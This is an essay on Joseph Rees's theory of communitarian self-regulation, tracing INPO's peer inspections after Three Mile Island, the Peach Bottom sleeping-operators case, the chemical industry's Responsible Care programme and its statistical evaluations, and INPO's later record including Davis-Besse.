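# Joseph Rees's communitarian regulation: INPO and Responsible Care as models for AI labs

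## Three Mile Island and Rees's theory of self-policing, 1979 to 1994

In communitarian regulation, the members of an industry regulate it themselves, through an association that sets norms and presses firms to meet them. The term comes from *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, an American scholar of regulation. The book draws on well over a hundred interviews to examine how nuclear safety in the United States changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It focuses on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the electric utilities founded in 1979 to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Rees later applied his argument to the chemical industry, and since 2023 several writers have proposed INPO as a model for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

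Rees wanted to know why independent firms would police one another, since each has its own owners and budget, and safety costs money. A utility would obviously want other utilities to run their reactors carefully, but it is harder to see why it would pay for inspectors who criticise its own managers, lend them its best operators, and put pressure on another utility that ignores them.

### The accident and the founding of INPO

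Early on 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the flow of water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A misleading indicator light led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. They thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation reached the public. In his book *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety regulator, nevertheless ranks the accident as the most important single event in the history of American nuclear regulation.

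In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, had already faced the same stuck valve and made the same mistake with the cooling water. They caught the mistake in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

William Lee, INPO's first chairman, told the NRC's commissioners in March 1980 that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was wrong (*Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). A plant could satisfy every rule and still have operators who did not understand what their instrument readings meant.

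Lee dated the decision to set up a joint body to April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident. According to a meeting note by the NRC (1979), the founders still had to convince about 250 utility chief executives that summer and planned regional meetings to do so. INPO was formally established in December. The utilities' plans predated the October report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, although WANO's *Our History*, a page by the international association of nuclear operators, presents INPO's founding as a response to the commission. By March 1980 INPO had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first commander of the *Nautilus*, the Navy's first nuclear submarine.

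### Why a firm would free ride

The utilities were "hostages of each other" because they had a shared reputation. An accident at one company would damage the trust that the public, Congress and the NRC had in all of them. Lee told the commissioners that the utilities depended on each other both for safety and for the survival of nuclear power.

Shared reputation gives firms a reason to want an industry-wide standard, but it does not give any single firm sufficient reason to meet it. Suppose any firm in an industry of ten can spend 3 on extra care, which makes a ruinous accident less likely and so saves every firm 1. Together the ten firms save 10, but the firm that spent 3 gets back only 1 and ends up 2 worse off.

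If all ten firms spend, each gains 10, pays 3, and is 7 better off than if none did. But a firm that stops while the other nine continue gains 9 and pays nothing. If *k* of the other firms spend, a firm gets *k* by staying out and *k* + 1 − 3, or *k* − 2, by joining in, so staying out is better by 2 whatever the others do. Economists call it free riding when a firm benefits from other firms' safety efforts without bearing the cost itself.

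An association can change this calculation by imposing an expected loss of more than 2 on firms that stay out. If its inspectors catch a slack firm with probability *p*, and the firm then suffers a loss *S* through embarrassment, insurance costs or trouble with its board, a calculating firm complies once *p* × *S* is greater than 2. If the inspectors catch only half the offenders, the loss has to be more than 4.

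Lowering the cost of care also encourages firms to take it, and nuclear utilities were unusually able to pass that cost on. Most were local monopolies with prices set by state commissions, so they hardly competed with one another. Lee reminded the NRC that the President had urged those commissions to let utilities recover safety spending promptly. In the example, a firm that can pass on 2.5 of its cost of 3 to customers makes a small profit by taking care, so it needs no pressure.

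### Industrial morality and communal pressure

Rees thought that something besides calculation was at work. The part of *Hostages of Each Other* on communitarian regulation has two chapters, "Industrial Morality" and "Communal Pressure". Industrial morality is his term for an industry's shared, public standards of right conduct, which members use to judge one another. These standards define what a good nuclear operator does, including a great deal that no law requires. Communal pressure is the pressure other members put on a manager who falls short. The next part, "Institutionalizing Responsibility", covers the hoped-for result, in which a plant's own people hold themselves to the standards and outside pressure becomes less necessary.

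*Industry self-regulation* (Gunningham and Rees, 1997) later argued that economics had largely overlooked this kind of control because it looks at individuals when it should look at groups. In the ten-firm example, this would mean that *S* is not fixed. A remark from a competitor's chief executive may put considerable pressure on a firm if the industry has a common idea of good conduct, but puts none on it otherwise.

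The NRC, by contrast, regulated by government command. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Regulation*, written in 1987, described it as relying mostly on detailed prescription, specifying how utilities were to build, maintain and operate their plants and checking each part against the specification. The NRC could also fine a utility or close its plant. INPO could do neither, but it could criticise conduct that broke no rule. Rules usually set a minimum, but Wilkinson told the commissioners in 1980 that his board had asked for excellence.

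INPO told its members in confidence what was wrong with them. It was not meant to defend them to outsiders or do their public relations, as a trade association would. Mike Wallace, a former utility executive, listed "not an advocate" among its defining features in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (2011). Confidentiality made frank criticism easier to give and to take, but it also meant that outsiders had to trust INPO's account of how well it was doing.

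### How INPO worked

Papers from Peach Bottom, a troubled station in Pennsylvania, show much of INPO's method. John Austin, president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent them to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

INPO began with broad standards, which it called performance objectives. One was that operators' knowledge and performance should support safe and reliable operation, and the utility had to work out how to achieve this. INPO also provided more specific guidelines and "good practices", some as detailed as model checklists for an operator's rounds.

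Teams of evaluators then visited each plant. Visits to Peach Bottom lasted two weeks. The teams included "peer evaluators" from other utilities. Wilkinson wanted each of these people for a year or two, partly because they knew the work and partly because they would go home having seen the good and the bad at many plants. The evaluators spent their time watching people. In December 1985 they followed Peach Bottom's crews through changes of shift and found a control room supervisor who thought a running pump was out of service. The team used such observations to draw up findings and recommendations, then went through them with the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. The next team checked whether anything had changed.

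Each evaluation also produced an overall rating, on a scale where 5 was the lowest category. At Peach Bottom, INPO gave the rating to the chief executive and his deputy. According to Rees, INPO also took the more painful step of showing the ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities at their annual meeting. An executive whose plant was rated 5 then had to sit among colleagues who knew his rating and knew that an accident at his plant would hurt them too.

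INPO also circulated operating experience so that crews could learn from one another. In December 1983, after a series of mistakes with control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction, Zack Pate, then INPO's executive vice president, wrote to its members urging them to discuss the events with every shift. A fuller report followed. At Peach Bottom, the training coordinator put the report on the operators' monthly reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. In March 1986, a Peach Bottom crew mishandled its control rods. INPO's reviewer did not think training had been a major factor, because the plant's courses covered the subject, but Pate went to Philadelphia to complain that the operators had not studied the earlier cases.

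The last element was the accreditation of training programmes, which took time to affect the control room. None of the four operators involved in the control rod error had taken the accredited initial course.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

Peach Bottom is the best-documented case of a utility that resisted INPO. The dates contradict any account in which INPO lost patience and called in the NRC to close the plant. They come mainly from a letter that Pate, by then INPO's president, wrote to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board on 11 January 1988. The letter is among the papers that Austin forwarded.

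In December 1984 INPO's fourth evaluation found performance declining. Its representatives told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that plant managers expected head office to undercut them if they tried. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. It rated the plant 5. Of the 44 plants INPO had evaluated since its previous visit, only three others had done as badly.

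At the exit meeting in January 1986, the company's managers came ready to dispute whatever they could. They won four or five points, and the discussion did not get much further. INPO's statement at that meeting is a fair example of industrial morality in use. INPO reminded the company that membership carried a commitment to strive for excellence, and questioned whether Philadelphia Electric was "fulfilling its commitment to the industry", without citing any rule. Pate then wrote to Everett, warning that nothing would improve until Everett himself admitted the need for real change. Everett replied that Pate had misread him, that the company knew it had much to do, and that its objections were meant to help INPO.

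The NRC was also pressing the company, with little more success. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for a string of errors by licensed operators and warned Everett about complacency among them. That November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. INPO had just evaluated the plant again. It saw some progress and raised the rating to 4, but 23 findings from that visit concerned old problems, compared with 25 the year before.

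On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant to shut down. The tip came from engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to make the shifts more professional. They went to the NRC after raising the problem with the company's managers without result. INPO learned from the company in May how widespread the sleeping had been.

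Everett then asked INPO for help, and Pate assembled a panel of four managers from well-run utilities and one INPO official. In August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In it, the company put most of the blame on the plant and proposed psychological assessments for the operators. Pate told the board committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that head office had not changed and the improvements would not last. But at a public meeting on 14 September, the NRC's commissioners rejected the idea that the trouble lay mainly at the plant, and their chairman, Lando Zech, told Everett that he needed to see results.

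INPO's next evaluation returned Peach Bottom to a rating of 5. When the team reported to head office in October, Everett asked why it was bringing him all these problems just after the company had reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the files from its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The files contained a seven-inch stack of interview notes, in which witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

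In his letter of 11 January 1988, nine months after the shutdown, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He traced it to head office and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held accountable. INPO asked the company to send copies to the plant's co-owners, to senior NRC officials, and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' jointly owned insurer, which already required INPO's evaluation reports. So INPO did use the NRC, but as another audience for its criticism.

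Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January, remarking that it raised no new substantive issues, and resigned five days later. Everett retired on 13 April. Both departure dates come from a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, which attributes Everett's departure directly to INPO's criticism. The plant stayed shut for another year. Zech (1988) told Congress that restart would require substantial changes at every level of the company. In April 1989 the commissioners voted three to nil to allow the restart, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

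### Peer pressure and the regulator behind it

For more than two years before the shutdown, INPO used nearly every measure it had on Philadelphia Electric: early inspections, the lowest rating, letters to the chief executive and private visits from INPO's president. The company responded with improvement programmes, but operators continued to sleep on duty. Peer pressure alone failed to correct the problem, but so did the NRC's ordinary measures, so the years before 1987 are poor evidence that government command works better. The shutdown order, which only the NRC could issue, changed the company's position. Three Mile Island Alert cites a press estimate that replacement electricity was costing the company an extra $5 million a month, and only the NRC could end that expense.

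After the order, INPO's opinion counted for much more. In the terms of the ten-firm example, the NRC had turned INPO's disapproval from a small *S* into a large one. Pate's letter probably hastened the departure of two executives. It was blunt about head office, it came from the executives' own industry, and it went to the directors who could replace them. But Zech had already told Everett in public that the company's corporate management problems were serious, and the company still had to satisfy the NRC before it could run either reactor. Nobody can say whether the same letter would have had the same effect on a company whose plant was earning money.

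The case also shows a weakness in *p*, the chance of being caught. INPO had rightly criticised the supervision of Peach Bottom's shifts for years, but it raised the plant's rating a few months before contractors reported what was happening in the control room. Announced inspections will miss some of what crews do at other times, and INPO depended on the company to report the rest.

A defender of Rees can fairly object that Peach Bottom is unrepresentative, and that a theory should not be judged by INPO's most stubborn member. Where a chief executive felt ashamed of a bad rating and fixed the plant, no shutdown followed and no file of confidential letters reached the NRC's public records, so the successes of peer pressure are nearly invisible. Interviewing insiders, as Rees did, is one of the few ways to learn about these successes, but the lack of public records also makes his conclusion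 difficult to check. According to the publisher's description, *Hostages of Each Other* shows that self-regulation can be "remarkably effective". But the NRC was tightening its own requirements after Three Mile Island at the same time, and better performance across the industry is not enough to separate INPO's influence from the NRC's.

Secrecy also caused more practical problems. People living near a plant rated 5 in January 1986 had no right to know the rating. Governor Robert Casey of Pennsylvania seized on Pate's letter as soon as it became public. In a letter to the NRC on 4 February 1988, he thanked INPO for forcing out what the company had concealed, and demanded formal hearings at which the state could obtain documents and question witnesses under oath (Pennsylvania Office of the Governor 1988). Zech declined to hold the wider hearings Casey wanted, arguing in part that INPO's report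 and the NRC's own had already covered the problems. In September the state ordered the company and INPO to hand over their files. According to Three Mile Island Alert, an agreement on access was not reached until the following February.

Rees did not claim that an industry could do without the state. Gunningham and Rees examine self-regulation from five angles, which include external pressure and the roles of government and third parties. It is harder to say how well the theory applies to other industries. The nuclear utilities shared a technology and a single powerful regulator, hardly competed for customers, and could often recover the cost of safety through their prices. Without those conditions, the firm in the example again loses 2, with only its rivals' opinion of it to offset the loss.

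## Responsible Care after Bhopal, from Rees's 1997 study to the statistical tests

Like the nuclear utilities, American chemical companies in the 1980s shared a reputation. Unlike the utilities, they competed with one another and had no single regulator comparable to the NRC. This makes the chemical industry a harder test of Rees's theory. It is also a better documented one. Chemical plants have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, so outsiders could check what the industry's own scheme, Responsible Care, achieved.

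### Bhopal and the loss of public trust

On 3 December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) describes it as the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Insurers largely agreed, and by 1985 underwriters were wary of any business that handled chemicals, including those that posed no danger to the public.

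Bhopal came in the middle of a long decline in the chemical industry's public standing. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% and unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%, according to polling figures from its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant told one chemical company from another. Drawing on Rees, Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) explains that most chemicals pass through several firms before anyone buys the finished product, so the public heard about the risks and rarely noticed the benefits. Drug companies also make hazardous chemicals, but their customers feel the benefit directly, and the companies saw no need for a code.

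In an interview that Rees quotes, a vice president of Dow Chemical said that Dow could have the best record in the world, but "if another company had an accident, all of us would ...". The nuclear utilities had a similar problem. In October 1989 the CMA's members adopted Responsible Care, a scheme that Canadian producers had started, and made it a condition of membership.

### Codes without inspectors

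Members accepted ten guiding principles, such as responding to the community's concerns, reporting hazards promptly, and helping other firms that handle chemicals. Six codes gave the details in more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means looking after a chemical once suppliers or customers have it.

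The codes specified what a company had to organise but let it decide how much to achieve. Under the pollution prevention code, for example, members had to keep reducing waste and releases, but the CMA did not say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each year, every member assessed its own progress and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. According to Nash, the CMA's board did not at first know how individual members were doing, because only the consultant who added up the results saw each member's. One board member called the CMA's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA could in principle expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so, and antitrust law made harsher joint penalties risky.

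The CMA also differed from INPO in that it existed largely to protect its members from burdensome regulation. Sulphuric acid makers had founded its predecessor in 1872. In terms of the ten-firm example, the CMA had no inspectors to raise *p*, the chance of catching a slack firm, and few ways to raise *S*, the loss such a firm would suffer.

### What Rees expected of it

In *Development of Communitarian Regulation in the Chemical Industry* (1997), Rees nevertheless treated Responsible Care as the leading example of environmental regulation by an industry association. He saw this as a middle way between government command and leaving firms alone. The scheme's supporters relied on contact between managers. The CMA held thousands of meetings and forums, where companies with good programmes could find those without and press or help them to improve. Rees thought such close connections might let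 members police one another even though nobody inspected them.

King and Lenox report that Rees also compared the two programs and saw that INPO had fewer companies to deal with, less competition among them, and the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Responsible Care largely lacked these advantages, so its disappointing results on pollution do not refute Rees. But they do show how much of INPO's success may have depended on conditions that INPO did not create.

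Neil Gunningham and Rees published a general theory of self-regulation the same year. They argued only that self-regulation can be effective and efficient "at least in some contexts", and that mainstream regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. Two of their five vantage points, industrial morality and institutionalising responsibility, came from Rees's book on INPO. A third was "mediating institutions", meaning bodies that stand between the firm and the state. The other two, external pressure and the roles of the state and third parties, leave room for government to do what an association cannot. Gunningham had already been more critical of Responsible Care itself in *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council. He identified collective action problems and other weaknesses in the scheme, and argued that a different approach would regulate the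 industry more effectively.

### Who joined

King and Lenox ran the first large statistical test of Responsible Care. They collected EPA reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the facilities.

King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its danger, because a simple total of pounds would have counted arsenic the same as rubbing alcohol. They divided the pounds of each chemical released by the EPA's "reportable quantity", the smallest accidental spill that a company must report, and added up the results. A plant that released 10 pounds of a chemical reportable at 1 pound and 20,000 pounds of one reportable at 5,000 pounds would score 10 + 4, or 14. Other toxicity scales rank chemicals rather differently, but King and Lenox got the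 same findings with one of them.

They then estimated what a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit in that year. A facility that emitted more than this had positive "relative emissions". The comparison matters because even a well-run firm that makes synthetic fibres will pollute more than one that bottles industrial gases.

Firms with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members in 1990. This association is unlikely to be due to chance (coefficient 0.237, standard error 0.069). Larger firms, firms with familiar names, and firms in dirtier branches of the industry also joined more often.

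The free-riding problem explains the large firms' behavior quite well. In the ten-firm example, a company with four times the usual stake in the industry's reputation gets back 4 for the 3 it spends, so it will pay whether or not anyone else does. DuPont was in roughly this position.

The dirtier firms' membership is harder to interpret. King and Lenox interpreted this as adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts poor performers who want its good name. Membership could reassure neighbours and regulators, and could help a company show in court that it had followed accepted practice. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), Lenox called these members laggards and distinguished them from ordinary free riders, which stayed outside the scheme and were often small or made few chemicals. Laggards are arguably worse for the scheme because they erode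 the credibility that better members build.

But a scheme that really helped companies clean up would also attract dirty ones, since they have the most to learn. King and Lenox acknowledged this, and also that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully. Judging the scheme requires knowing whether members improved after they joined, which the membership figures don't show.

### Whether members cut their emissions faster

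King and Lenox estimated the difference in yearly improvement between members and non-members from 1990 to 1996. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

| Comparison | Estimate for members | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, members against non-members | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Facilities, members against non-members | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Firms, each against its own record | −0.070 | 0.040 |
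| Facilities, each against its own record | −0.009 | 0.021 |

The first two estimates are statistically significant but small. Yearly changes in firms' relative emissions had a standard deviation of about 0.4, so −0.045 is about a ninth of that. The last two estimates are not significant. They control for unmeasured, lasting differences between firms, but they depend on the few companies that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox therefore claimed only weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, but they were more confident that it had not sped improvement up.

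King and Lenox also looked at whether the industry cut emissions faster after 1990. Among non-members, the yearly cut in a firm's total toxic emissions grew by about 11 percentage points. Among members it grew by about 2. The gap is smaller for individual facilities, at about 13 points for non-members and 6 for members, but it is significant in every version. One defence of Responsible Care, which King and Lenox raised, is that it may have helped the environment by turning public attention to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would hide its main benefit. Another defence is that members which had looked unusually dirty in 1990 because of careful reporting had less real pollution left to cut.

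Nash added that toxic emissions were only part of what the codes covered. A study of 16 medium-sized members found that some had changed almost nothing, while others described a whole new way of thinking. But it also found widespread changes that the emissions data could not have shown. All 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and almost all had involved employees more in local community relations.

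The largest omission is accidents, which King and Lenox left out because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. But an accident had led the industry to adopt the scheme, and a company can run a safe plant that pollutes steadily. King and Lenox's results show that Responsible Care was probably a poor way to cut routine emissions, but they are no evidence on whether it made another Bhopal less likely.

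### Expulsion among the distributors

The CMA maintained that it had never expelled a member, although some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. Chemical distributors were much stricter with one another. Their association launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for self-assessment. It terminated three companies' memberships in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside verifier, and nine more after it introduced compulsory on-site audits in 1998.

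Nash traced this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check their distributors, and the distributors were tired of a separate audit for each manufacturer. A common audit saved them trouble, and a distributor that refused it could lose its suppliers, a commercial penalty that did not depend on shame. Nash suggested that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners. That is plausible, but she had no data on whether the audited distributors had fewer spills, and their association would not publish the names of the companies it expelled.

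### Share prices after other firms' accidents

Barnett and King tested whether Responsible Care protected the industry's reputation. They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured someone, and followed the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each. Before Bhopal, the average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and fell to almost nothing after it started.

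The 1.1% figure is good evidence that chemical firms were hostages of one another, at least for a few years. The later fall is harder to credit to the scheme, because other things changed after 1989 too. Barnett and King checked whether memories of Bhopal were simply fading and found no sign of it. They also found that the fall was concentrated in accidents at member companies, which suggests that the scheme contributed to it. They thought that members' disclosures, both before and after an accident, reassured investors.

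Members and non-members benefited equally, so a company could free ride by staying out, paying nothing, and still having a more stable share price.

Together with the emissions results, this looks awkward for Rees. The CMA spent millions on advertising while its members cut pollution no faster than nonmembers, and King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing only public perception. Also, if Responsible Care removed most of the harm that firms suffered from one another's accidents, it removed much of their reason to keep pressure on one another.

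### More pollution, fewer accidents

Two later studies by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger seem to contradict each other. Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, which makes members and non-members hard to compare. In both studies, the economists tried to address this by looking for something that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant under study. For instance, pressure on Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but would not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

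On this basis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of progress. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and found a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in only some versions of the model. The method also assumes that a technique learned in New Jersey does not make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, though they tested this assumption.

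Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) examines accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, define a reportable accident as one that kills somebody or puts at least three people in hospital. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A simpler method, which matches members with similar non-members, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year.

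This is the best evidence that Responsible Care did some good, and it concerns the danger that led to the scheme. The size of the effect is uncertain, since one estimate is more than four times the other. The larger estimate also assumes that pressure over pollution affects firms' accidents only by leading them to join. That assumption could be wrong, because a plant that expects pollution inspectors might also maintain its valves better.

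Both results can be true. A serious accident costs a company a great deal. Barnett and King put the loss at about 1.4% of its share value for an average accident, and a further 2.6% if an employee died. Legal emissions cost it much less. In the ten-firm example, a company that gets back 2.5 of the 3 it spends on preventing accidents needs only a little encouragement from its peers, or some good advice. When a company gets back almost nothing from cutting emissions, it needs a real penalty to make it act, and the CMA had none.

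### Rankings and outside certification

The association, which became the American Chemistry Council (ACC) in 2000, responded to criticism. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began telling a committee of its board which companies were behind. In June 2000 its board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on some parts of their performance and to circulate the list among them. Circulating a ranked list was much closer to INPO's practice of showing plant ratings to a room full of chief executives.

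It had also offered voluntary verification since 1994, and about half the members had gone through it by July 2000. The verifiers were a hired consultant, managers from other chemical companies and some outsiders, including someone from the community. They checked, for example, that a company had a written plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

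The larger reform came in 2002, when the ACC announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. According to a federal report that King cites in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a Tuck School of Business page, his work with Lenox contributed directly to the scheme's improvement. Growing legal requirements were another reason for the reform. By 2002, the law covered 75% of the scheme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. Once non-members had to follow most of the same practices, membership did less to set a company apart, though defenders can fairly say that the chemical companies had adopted good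 practices before they had to.

King and Lenox had proposed that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". Certification brought in outsiders, though not necessarily penalties. But in the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

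The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing goals, while the company still chose the goals. A defender could reply that many members had already accepted verification before 2005, so the new rule changed less than it seemed to. Accidents are also rare enough that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement, and if membership had already prevented most of them in the 1990s, auditors had fewer left to prevent.

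The ACC still presents the scheme as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% reduction in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Nobody can tell how much of that reduction is due to Responsible Care without figures for similar companies outside the scheme. Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, although members were improving no faster than other companies in that period.

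## INPO's record since Rees's book, and attempts to copy it

The case for INPO's success after 1994 rests largely on industry-wide trends, which have been very good. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as economists could for Responsible Care, which some chemical companies did not join.

### Reliability since Three Mile Island

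A plant's capacity factor is the electricity it produces in a year as a percentage of what it would produce if it ran at full power all year. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so owners run them whenever they can, and a low capacity factor usually means breakdowns or long repairs. The average for American reactors rose from under 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012).

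They also cite a 1996 statistical study that found running plants became less likely to have an unplanned outage after Three Mile Island. The risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest. That fits INPO's habit of concentrating on weak plants, although the worst performers in any group tend to move closer to the average anyway. An INPO index that combines capacity factor with measures of unplanned losses and automatic shutdowns almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

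INPO also lasted, and it grew. Its budget was $11 million in 1980, and *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the presidential commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, put it at $99 million for 2010. By then about 40% of sites had the top rating of 1, only 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. In January 2026 Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that just under 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention. These are INPO's own grades, so they are weak evidence of its success.

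It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Plants were already becoming more reliable with experience before the accident, although they improved faster afterwards. The NRC changed its oversight in the same period, and the utilities' research institute developed standard safety guidelines. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which spread common procedures. Owners also had more to gain from keeping their plants running. From 1988, for example, California let the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant sell its power at a fixed price well above running costs. Taylor and Wolak consider INPO a major factor, but they do not separate its effect from those of the other factors. Place gave the utilities' own staff most of the credit.

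Some evidence suggests that government scrutiny mattered too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. Longer reviews may have caught more faults, but this is only a correlation.

High output is also an imperfect sign of safety. A reactor can run at full power while its operators sleep, and an owner can raise output by putting off repairs.

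### The insurer behind the peer pressure

One chief executive told Rees that INPO's annual reading of the ratings was "management by embarrassment". A bad rating also costs money. Federal law limits what a utility must pay the public after a nuclear accident, but the utility still bears its own losses, such as a damaged reactor, site clean-up and months without power to sell. Utilities insure against these losses through their joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL).

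*Changing Business as Usual* explains how NEIL's insurance depends on INPO. NEIL requires a reactor owner to be an active INPO member. An owner that leaves INPO must tell NEIL promptly and show how it will get equivalent oversight. No owner had left by 2011. If one had, NEIL's board would quickly have discussed withdrawing its insurance. NEIL's staff visit INPO at least once a year to read its site ratings, but are not given copies. Sites with top ratings pay lower premiums than sites with poor ones.

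INPO membership is therefore voluntary in law but close to compulsory in practice. In the ten-firm example, NEIL adds a financial cost to *S*, the slack firm's loss, so even a chief executive who feels no embarrassment has a reason to comply. This weakens the claim that peer pressure alone makes firms comply. It does not refute Rees, because the industry organises the financial penalty as well as the moral one. The utilities own NEIL, and their own people carry out many of the inspections. The commission called the financial incentive "tremendous" but did not say how much premiums varied, so its account does not show how much embarrassment adds to that incentive.

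After Chernobyl, the nuclear industry founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) as a global version of INPO. In *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, Blandford and May (2012) argue that WANO has no real authority or effective financial incentives and therefore mainly shares information. In the United States, by contrast, insurers and investors use INPO's ratings. WANO's experience suggests that peer review alone has limited force, though the comparison is rough because WANO also has to work across many legal systems.

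### Davis-Besse and the price of confidentiality

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, found a cavity about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside.

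Davis-Besse is an embarrassment for both INPO and the NRC. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense. INPO was visiting every American plant about every two years while the acid was causing the damage. It gave no site a 5, its lowest rating, between the late 1980s and 2011, so Davis-Besse cannot have received one in the years before the discovery. INPO's own review afterwards blamed managers who had drifted from keeping high standards to justifying minimum ones, the kind of failing that its evaluators are supposed to notice.

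INPO's evaluations are confidential, so outsiders have no regular way to learn whether its teams missed the problem or raised it and the owner ignored them. INPO needed better inspections if its teams missed the problem, or a stronger penalty if the owner ignored them.

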